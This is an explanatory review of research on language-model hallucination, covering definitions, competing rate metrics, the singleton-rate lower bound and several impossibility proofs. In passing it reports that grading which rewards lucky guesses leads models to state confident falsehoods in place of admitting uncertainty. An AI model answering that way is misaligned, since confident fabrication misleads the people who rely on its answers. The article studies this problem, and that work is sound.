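# Do AI hallucination rates fall with larger models and better training?

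## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements that sound as fluent and confident as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, or fabrications. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

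Most of the evidence fits a definition of hallucination as either a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or a claim that the source given to the model does not support.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

A model answering from memory can make false claims about the world, as in the PGGB case. A model given a text, such as an article to summarise, can also misrepresent that text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) called the first fault factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses these categories.

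A hallucinated sentence is often both false and unsupported by the source text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. Under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, a true statement also counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it. For example, a model might call water odorless when summarizing a passage that says water has a smell.

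The document-based sense is the older one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats "hallucination" as the opposite of faithfulness to a source. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, the word came to cover false claims in general, and its meaning still varies. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests, separates hallucination from factual error and checks answers from memory against the model's training data. By that definition, a model that faithfully repeats a mistake from its training text has not hallucinated, though its reader is just as misinformed. The definition is also hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*,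 Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to unify these definitions by requiring every test to specify the "world" against which it checks the model, whether that is a database of facts or one supplied article. It is sensible to require the same of any published hallucination rate.

Confidence also matters, because a model that replies "I don't know" is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Some published hallucination rates may therefore count an admission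 of ignorance as the same kind of error as an invented date.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the confident errors by whether rewording the question ever produced the right answer. They used 30 paraphrases of each question and varied the instructions and the randomness of the model's output. If any version worked, the model had the information, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people's habit of answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. If no version worked and the model never voiced doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Existing remedies corrected illusions far more often than confabulations. Trying more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of these questions the model cannot answer correctly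 however they are asked.

### Training, scale, abstention and calibration

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text from the words before it (strictly, each next token, which is a word or piece of a word). At every step it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that came next slightly more probable. To write, the finished model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking it true or false. The model learns what fluent writing looks like, and it learns facts to the extent that they help it predict the next word.

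Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Feedback training is post-training that rewards the answers people or automatic graders prefer. When it relies on human ratings, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers later used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the grader gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", the model will learn to guess.

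Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training data and computation. These three tend to grow together. New models also usually have new post-training, so comparing this year's model with last year's seldom shows which change caused a difference in hallucination rate. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a family of models that differ in little else.

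Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. To abstain well, a model needs some usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong, so it matters how well the model is calibrated, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated language model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

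Calibration differs from both knowledge and truthfulness. A model that answered every question wrong, with 0% confidence each time, would be perfectly calibrated. OpenAI notes that a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

### Several numbers under one name

The simplest tests put short factual questions with a single right answer. Many are closed-book, meaning that the model answers from memory, without documents or search. A grader sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. From the same four counts come two quite different measures of fabrication:

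- wrong-answer share = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The wrong-answer share is the proportion of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it measures how often the model asserts something false rather than holding back when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate this way, as does the current edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Kalai and colleagues and OpenAI instead use "hallucination rate" to mean the wrong-answer share. Under the *AA-Omniscience* definition, wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

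Three invented models, each facing the same 1,000 questions, show how far the measures can diverge. None of them gives partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 480 | 120 | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| B | 600 | 320 | 80 | 60% | 80% | 32% |
| C | 400 | 60 | 540 | 40% | 10% | 6% |

Model A fails to answer 600 questions correctly, and on 480 of them it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so its hallucination rate is 80%. Model B misses only 400 questions but gives wrong answers to 320 of them, which is also 80%. B's users see a third fewer false answers than A's, but its hallucination rate is the same because it is just as likely to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Model C answers as many questions correctly as A but declines far more often, so both its number of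 false answers and its hallucination rate are much lower than A's.

So a developer who announces that a new model "hallucinates less" may have built a model like B or one like C. Someone who needs answers gets more of them from B, while someone who acts on whatever the model asserts is safer with C, whose attempted answers are wrong 13% of the time, compared with 35% for B. The hallucination rate can also rise while wrong answers become less common. A model that gives 900 right answers, gives 90 wrong ones and declines 10 questions has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it answers only 9% of all questions wrongly.

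Real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but by the formula above its hallucination rate is about 99%, compared with 33% for the newer model.

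Model C is idealised in that it declines only questions it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, once with the plain questions and once with an added note that only correct answers would earn credit. With the note, non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The model's caution had therefore prevented about 56 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about six right ones, which looks like a good trade for most purposes. The experiment also shows that the hallucination rate depends heavily on the prompt. One added sentence raised wrong answers from about 25% to 98% of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, with no retraining.

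A long answer, such as a biography or a legal memo, may contain dozens of claims, so a tester can measure either the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false and that the errors are independent. An answer with 20 claims then has a 33% chance of containing a false one (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an answer with 100 claims has an 87% chance. For 100-claim answers, the same model's hallucination rate could fairly be reported as 2% or 87%. If a model's answers grow longer, more of them may contain errors even if a smaller share of its claims are false. Per-claim rates also depend on how the text is divided into claims, which is hard to decide when sentences are vague.

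The stricter count suits work that a single fabrication would ruin. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test in which work containing a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

Figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seem to conflict if readers overlook these differences. Jackson and colleagues give it a hallucination rate of 81%. The SimpleQA scores in Kalai and colleagues imply that it answered about 44% of all questions wrongly. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that the company Vectara put the rate at 1.4%. Much of the gap between the first two figures comes from their different denominators. With an accuracy of 39%, the 81% rate means wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, which is close to the SimpleQA result. The 1.4% is not comparable with either, because Vectara's test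 supplies a document and measures only whether the model stays within it.

### Does the rate fall, and is there a floor?

The next questions are whether hallucination rates fall as models grow and their training improves, and whether some kind of error will remain however capable the models become.

Kalai and colleagues write that rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but they do not say how much of the fall came from models knowing more and how much from models declining to answer more often. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are consistent because the share of wrong answers is the share of questions the model cannot answer correctly multiplied by the share of those it answers anyway, and the product is zero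 if either factor is. A permanent gap in knowledge therefore does not by itself keep the hallucination rate above zero.

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The harder question is how low the rate can go in a model that still answers most of what people ask it.

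## Why learning from text produces errors about rarely mentioned facts

Even if every sentence in its training text were true, a language model that imitated the text well would still write some false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no pattern and related the minimum error rate to the share of facts that the text mentions exactly once. In an OpenAI preprint from September 2025, revised and published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that receive questions and can decline to answer. Both results concern base models, which have been through only pretraining.

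### Good predictions, false statements

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. People often write sentences like this, so a program that predicts text well has to give them some probability. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is working correctly. But if the same program writes freely, it will produce false sentences of this kind, because nearly every combination of person, food, place and day is false.

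Facts of this kind are arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observation, from systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules. The original proof makes the same distinction. For example, it is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523. A model can get this right even if no training document contains it, and the proof gives no reason to expect errors on such facts.

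Kalai and Vempala made their other assumptions as favourable to the model as they could. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and no user asks a misleading question. If errors appear even then, bad data can't be the whole explanation.

The proof also requires the model to be calibrated, in a sense that differs from the usual one. A model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. Such a model writes about obscure people's birthdays roughly as often as its training text does.

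### Estimating what the text leaves out

Finding the minimum error rate requires knowing how many true facts are missing from the training text, which nobody can count directly. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating that number.

Suppose a text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each of those 2,000 would be new to someone who had read the other 9,999 statements. Since 20% of the statements are new relative to the rest, the next birthday that anyone writes down also has about a 20% chance of being new.

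A calibrated model will match that proportion, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be absent from its training text. The model can't tell from the text which of these are correct, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of them will be false.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a formula, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

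The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, *n*. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the proportions of real text. The third term is negligible for facts such as paper citations, where plausible fakes vastly outnumber real papers. For birthdays, however, it is 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel any realistic monofact rate, a problem the later paper fixes.

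No proof could establish a minimum hallucination rate much above the monofact rate without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala show this by describing a program that memorises its training facts. Most of the time it repeats one of them at random, but with a probability equal to the monofact rate it writes a random statement that the text does not contain. The program is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

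### Writing is at least as hard as checking

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument that also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. They compare writing with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write, and a tester can treat a high probability as a "yes".

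In the test, every plausible statement belongs either to a set *V* of valid statements or to a set *E* of errors. Half of the test items come from the distribution that produced the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are picked at random from *E*. An item is labelled valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and labelled an error otherwise. This cut-off is the probability each error would have if the model generated only errors, all with equal probability.

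Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that get the wrong label ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
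- δ is a calibration gap. Take every statement to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of these and how often real text contains one.

The factor of two follows from the two kinds of wrong label. One kind is an error that gets past the cut-off and is labelled "valid". Each such error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, because errors fill half the test and share it equally. The model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

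Now suppose that valid statements fall below the cut-off. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they get at most |*V*|/|*E*|, however common they are in real text. A calibrated model still writes below-cut-off statements about as often as real text contains them, so the rest of that probability goes to errors. Valid statements make up half of the test, so the errors in writing are again about twice the errors in labelling, less the two correction terms.

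For an arbitrary fact that the text never mentions, labelling is close to random guessing, so err_iiv is near one half and the error rate is near 100%. For spelling, a decent model separates valid from invalid strings almost perfectly, so err_iiv is near zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate. Consistent with this, modern models rarely misspell words.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. The theorem would be of little interest if δ were usually large. If a model writes above-cut-off statements less often than real text contains them, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining rewards. The slope of the training loss with respect to this factor equals δ in size, so δ is zero wherever such a change can't reduce the loss.

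GPT-4, a model from 2023, provides some evidence for this. OpenAI's charts showed that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that their proof uses a different kind of calibration, so the charts are weak evidence at best.

This applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, whatever its architecture and whether or not it produces one word at a time.

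### The birthday example in numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues combine this argument with Turing's estimate. They now allow prompts, such as a request for a named person's birthday, and they count "I don't know" as a valid reply. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by *N*. A celebrity whose birthday appears 500 times adds 500 to *N*, not 1.

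With 2,000 singletons among 10,000 examples, the singleton rate is 20%, and one should expect a base model to give wrong birthdays about 20% of the time or more. That is the informal reading. The formal guarantee is much weaker for small samples, because the third term is large. Setting δ to zero:

| Birthday examples | Singletons | Singleton rate | Sample-size correction | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
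|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 90 points | none |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 20% | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The same theorem describes a calibrated method whose error rate, with 100 million examples, would be at most about 20.1%. So for a large training set, the 20% lower limit is close to the best error rate that any calibrated model can achieve.

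The unavoidable errors are about birthdays that never appear in the training text. A model with a perfect memory would get all 2,000 of the birthdays that appear once right, but the number of these birthdays can be used to estimate how many others are missing. Real models also fail to retain some facts that appear only once, which adds to the total errors.

The 20% figure also depends on questions coming up in the same proportions as in the training text. If users asked only about people whose birthdays the text never mentions, a base model that named a date would be right about once in 365 tries. The bound would be irrelevant if they asked only about Einstein, whose birthday the text mentions often.

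Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the text, and otherwise gives a date. The formula already accounts for this by counting only the examples that give a real answer.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, by controlling how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

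The rise to only 50% is consistent with the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the formula subtracts it. But it shows that the monofact rate alone is a poor predictor of the number of errors. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the kind of model and data, and they claim support only for its general direction.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also made some models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smallest T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced fewer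 low-confidence statements.

The trick was less reliable in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but late repetition increased them. The experiments support the theory's claim that miscalibration can lower the error rate, but they used small models and artificial facts. They are also not fully independent of the theory, because the published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

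### Errors that a better model removes

Many errors have a different cause. The training text contains what the model needs, but the model can't use it. In May 2025 OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. The correct answer, 1, requires no obscure fact, but language models process text as tokens, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got the right answer.

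The theory also covers errors caused by the limits of a type of model. Any family of models has a lowest misclassification rate that even its best member can reach, and Theorem 1 converts that into a minimum rate of errors in writing. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Suppose one has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It bases its choice only on "out of", so it treats both sentences identically and gets at least half of the completions wrong. More training text would not help, but a model that can use the whole sentence does not have this limitation.

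Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and papers, but rarity is a less obvious explanation for these errors. Most publications appear in many places, such as CVs, library indexes and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a reason, because a model's parameters, even when they far outnumber the titles, must also store a great deal else. Kalai and colleagues likewise suspect that models represent titles poorly, and note that a simple database of titles compiled from the same training text is more reliable than a neural network. If they are right, fabricated references should become rarer as models improve, even while fabricated birthdays persist.

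### What more parameters and more data change

A larger model can store more of its training text and represent more complicated patterns. Both reduce letter-counting errors and invented references, and help with facts that appear once and that a smaller model would have lost. But the singleton bound does not depend on the number of parameters. It holds for any method of learning from the same *N* examples, so a base model a thousand times larger would face the same minimum error rate if it stayed calibrated.

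More data can supply missing facts, but whether it lowers the error rate depends on what the new text contains. Text that mostly repeats familiar facts reduces the share of facts that appear only once, while local obituaries and town meeting minutes add many such facts and may leave the share unchanged. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law collections, where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training text, which leaves more facts with a single mention.

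Models can improve for users even if the singleton rate stays constant. A model trained on ten times as much text may know ten times as many birthdays, so people who ask about the added ones get the right answer. The minimum error rate reflects the mix of facts in the text. Obscure facts make up more of that mix as the text grows, but they don't necessarily make up more of what people ask about.

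*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model would need more text than any feasible corpus contains to get millions of rare names, dates and figures right. Its calculation requires the model to get all of them right at once, which is much stricter than requiring a low error rate. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that errors will vanish, but they could still become rare.

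Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, observe that under the basic assumptions of the 2023 proof, the minimum hallucination rate shrinks as the training set grows and eventually disappears. If there were a million unseen statements for every true fact, for example, the formula would guarantee no minimum once the training set passed about a million documents. These assumptions alone therefore don't rule out the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala close this gap by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability of appearing in future text.

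Das and Srivastava do not need the extra assumption. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes something absent from its training data, and prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, however much data it has. Giving up calibration therefore does not by itself prevent hallucination if the model keeps producing new statements.

### How far the assumptions hold

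This last result is narrower than it sounds. As Das and Srivastava explain, the framework does not define truth by meaning. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training text might produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia lacks. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for a new sum or a valid deduction, where there can be good grounds for a statement the model has never seen.

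Many facts are partly predictable from others. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people with predictable eating habits, whose lunches a model could guess from earlier ones. They concede that facts overlap, that their assumptions may fail where there is even a mild pattern, and that the messiness of real text might make the true minimum hallucination rate lower than their formula implies. Das and Srivastava, by contrast, expect the conclusions to hold, or grow stronger, in realistic settings. That seems right for false training data and misleading questions, which can only add errors, but doubtful for facts that a capable model can partly infer.

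The theory also doesn't yet give a hallucination rate for any actual chatbot. The 20% for birthdays is an illustration, as is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that perhaps half of all posts about everyday events appear only once. The theory doesn't extend to summaries of a supplied document either. A program could in principle check each claim in a summary against the source and remove those that fail, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors in summaries must occur.

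The bound applies only while a model keeps to the proportions of its training text, and this is its most important limit. Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's preprint limits that claim to base models. The preprint gives the example of a program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program makes no errors, so by Theorem 1 its δ must be large. It is large because the program says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text.

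A large δ is not a defect in a finished chatbot. A model that declines whenever it is unsure does not produce statements in the same proportions as its training text, but its confidence can still match its accuracy, which is the calibration users need. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect well-behaved models to be poorly calibrated in their theorem's sense. Post-training can move a model toward declining when unsure, although they argue that the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

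## Whether mathematical proofs make hallucination inevitable

The singleton bound covers only base models whose output keeps to the proportions of their training text. Several other proofs are meant to cover every language model, however its developers build or train it. The best-known ones show that a system that has to answer every possible question will get some wrong. They do not show how often users would encounter these errors, and most do not rule out a system that avoids them by declining to answer.

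### Correct answers chosen to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, replace the real world with a "formal world" in which each question has exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong answer to at least one of infinitely many questions, whether or not that answer sounds plausible or confident.

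Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, in which each stage of a model's training has its own entry, and a list of all possible questions. The proof then chooses the correct answers so that every model on the list fails. In this invented example, all the answers are numbers:

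| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **3** | 8 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | **7** | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 8 | **5** |
| Correct answers, version 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Correct answers, version 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

In version 1, each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it, so model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. If both lists go on forever, every model gets at least one question wrong. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained model is another row with its own wrong answer.

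In version 2, each correct answer is one more than the largest number in its column from the top row down to the bold number. Now A is wrong on every question, B on every question from the second onward, and C on every question from the third onward, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

The argument's weakness is that it sets the correct answers after the models have answered, whereas in reality the truth doesn't depend on what a model says. If question 1 asks how many sides a triangle has and model A answers 3, model A is right, and nobody can change the correct answer to 4. The theorem shows that no training method succeeds in every conceivable world, not that every method fails in this one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because the formal world is part of the real world. But the real world has only one set of correct answers, and the proof doesn't show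 that any particular model must get some of them wrong.

The argument for inevitability is stronger for specific tasks that take too long to compute. One is listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these, so each extra character doubles the work. Another is deciding which statements are provable in Presburger arithmetic, a theory of adding and comparing whole numbers. This takes even more time in the worst case. Adding layers to a model lets it handle more tasks, but its computing time still grows far more slowly than these tasks require.

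Xu and colleagues also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to one that can use a database, search engine or calculator, because these supply information beyond the training examples. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because a program that always replies "I don't know" is hallucination-free.

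### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the negative result and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every possible model errs infinitely often. No program can compute those answers, because such a program would itself be a model that never errs.

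They then consider how likely a model is to give an unacceptable answer to a question that someone actually asks. This probability can be tiny even if the model fails on infinitely many questions. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on fewer than one query in a million.

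Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and whatever people tend to ask. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers. There are only finitely many questions below any given length, and very long questions are rare, so a large enough memory will cover nearly everything people ask. This result is consistent with the singleton bound, which estimates how much a given body of text leaves out, because here the text grows until it leaves out almost nothing.

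Nobody could build this program, because in the worst case the memoriser needs examples of nearly all possible strings, and 26 letters and a space make about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no other method can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples without assuming something about how language or the world is structured. Their guarantee also requires every training answer to be acceptable and training questions to follow the same distribution as users' questions. So they refute the claim that diagonal arguments force a high error rate, but they don't show that a practical system can reach a low one.

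### Questions that no program can settle

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies this to language models. If a model could always say correctly whether a Python program will stop, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any model must also err on infinitely many programs, since otherwise someone could correct it with a finite list of exceptions. Unlike the diagonal table, this argument uses facts fixed in advance, because each program either stops or doesn't. But it still assumes the model has to answer.

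In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the much broader claim that every stage of a model's work, from gathering training data to writing the answer, has some chance of producing a hallucination, and that fact-checking can't eliminate that chance. They also define hallucination more broadly, to include true statements that nothing in the training data can verify.

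Their first argument, which relies heavily on that definition, has a model write that its training data leaves out some true facts. They count this sentence as a hallucination whether it is false or true, because even if it is true, the training data can't confirm it. But the sentence is obviously true of any real model, and a reader who believed it would not be misled.

Banerjee and colleagues also argue that finding a fact in the training data and working out what a user means are both undecidable, meaning that no program can do them correctly in every case. They equate each task with predicting what an arbitrary program will accept. For fact retrieval, they let the data grow without limit, but a simple search program can find a given sentence in any finite text.

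Finally, Banerjee and colleagues argue that a model can't know in advance when it will stop writing, so it can't know what it will write or check it beforehand, and might therefore write anything. But developers can cap the length of an answer and have another program check the finished draft before the user sees it. The checker may miss errors, but the halting problem doesn't prevent it from reading the draft. Banerjee and colleagues accept that better models may hallucinate less often, and claim only that the probability never reaches zero.

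A model can also correctly reply that a question has no yes-or-no answer. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested coding models and found that fabricated answers to theoretically impossible requests were far less common from the largest than from the smallest.

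In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) uses established results to show that declining to answer has a drawback. Imamura counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. In a rich enough formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. A program could search through all possible proofs until it proved or disproved a statement, but if the statement had neither a proof nor a disproof, the search would never end.

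Imamura shows that no program that always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. If such a program makes no mistakes, it must therefore sometimes say "I don't know" about a provable or disprovable statement.

This drawback doesn't arise in every field. Presburger arithmetic, whose problems Xu and colleagues list as taking too long for current models to solve, has a method that answers every question correctly given enough time. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often deployed systems hallucinate.

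### Avoiding invalid output by saying less

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies what a model can learn from valid examples alone. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, which could stand for true statements. The model sees examples of one language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. It must then produce new strings from the same language, and any string outside that language is a hallucination.

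Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that this is possible for any such list. Their algorithm produces only valid new strings after seeing finitely many examples, even if it can never identify the language. But it does this by leaving out some of the language's valid strings. They left open whether a model could avoid invalid output and still have breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

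Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upward. The examples so far are 5, −2, 17 and −9. A model can keep writing numbers above −9 forever without making a mistake. But if there is no minimum, a model that never goes below its lowest example will always miss valid numbers. If there is a minimum, a model that writes any whole number will produce invalid ones. More examples don't show whether there is a minimum, because any finite set of them fits both possibilities.

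Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for most interesting lists of languages. If a model could eventually produce every valid string and no invalid ones, one could test whether any string is valid by checking whether the model can produce it. Knowing which strings are invalid as well as which are valid is enough to identify the language. But E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most such lists, no method can identify the language from valid examples alone, so no such model can exist. The proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, including a language model connected to a code interpreter.

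The standard is very strict. A model fails if it has any chance of producing an invalid string, even one in a trillion. It also fails if there is any valid string it can't produce, although a useful chatbot doesn't need to be able to state every truth. The theorem rules out perfection on both counts, but it doesn't rule out a model that rarely errs and can say most of what people need.

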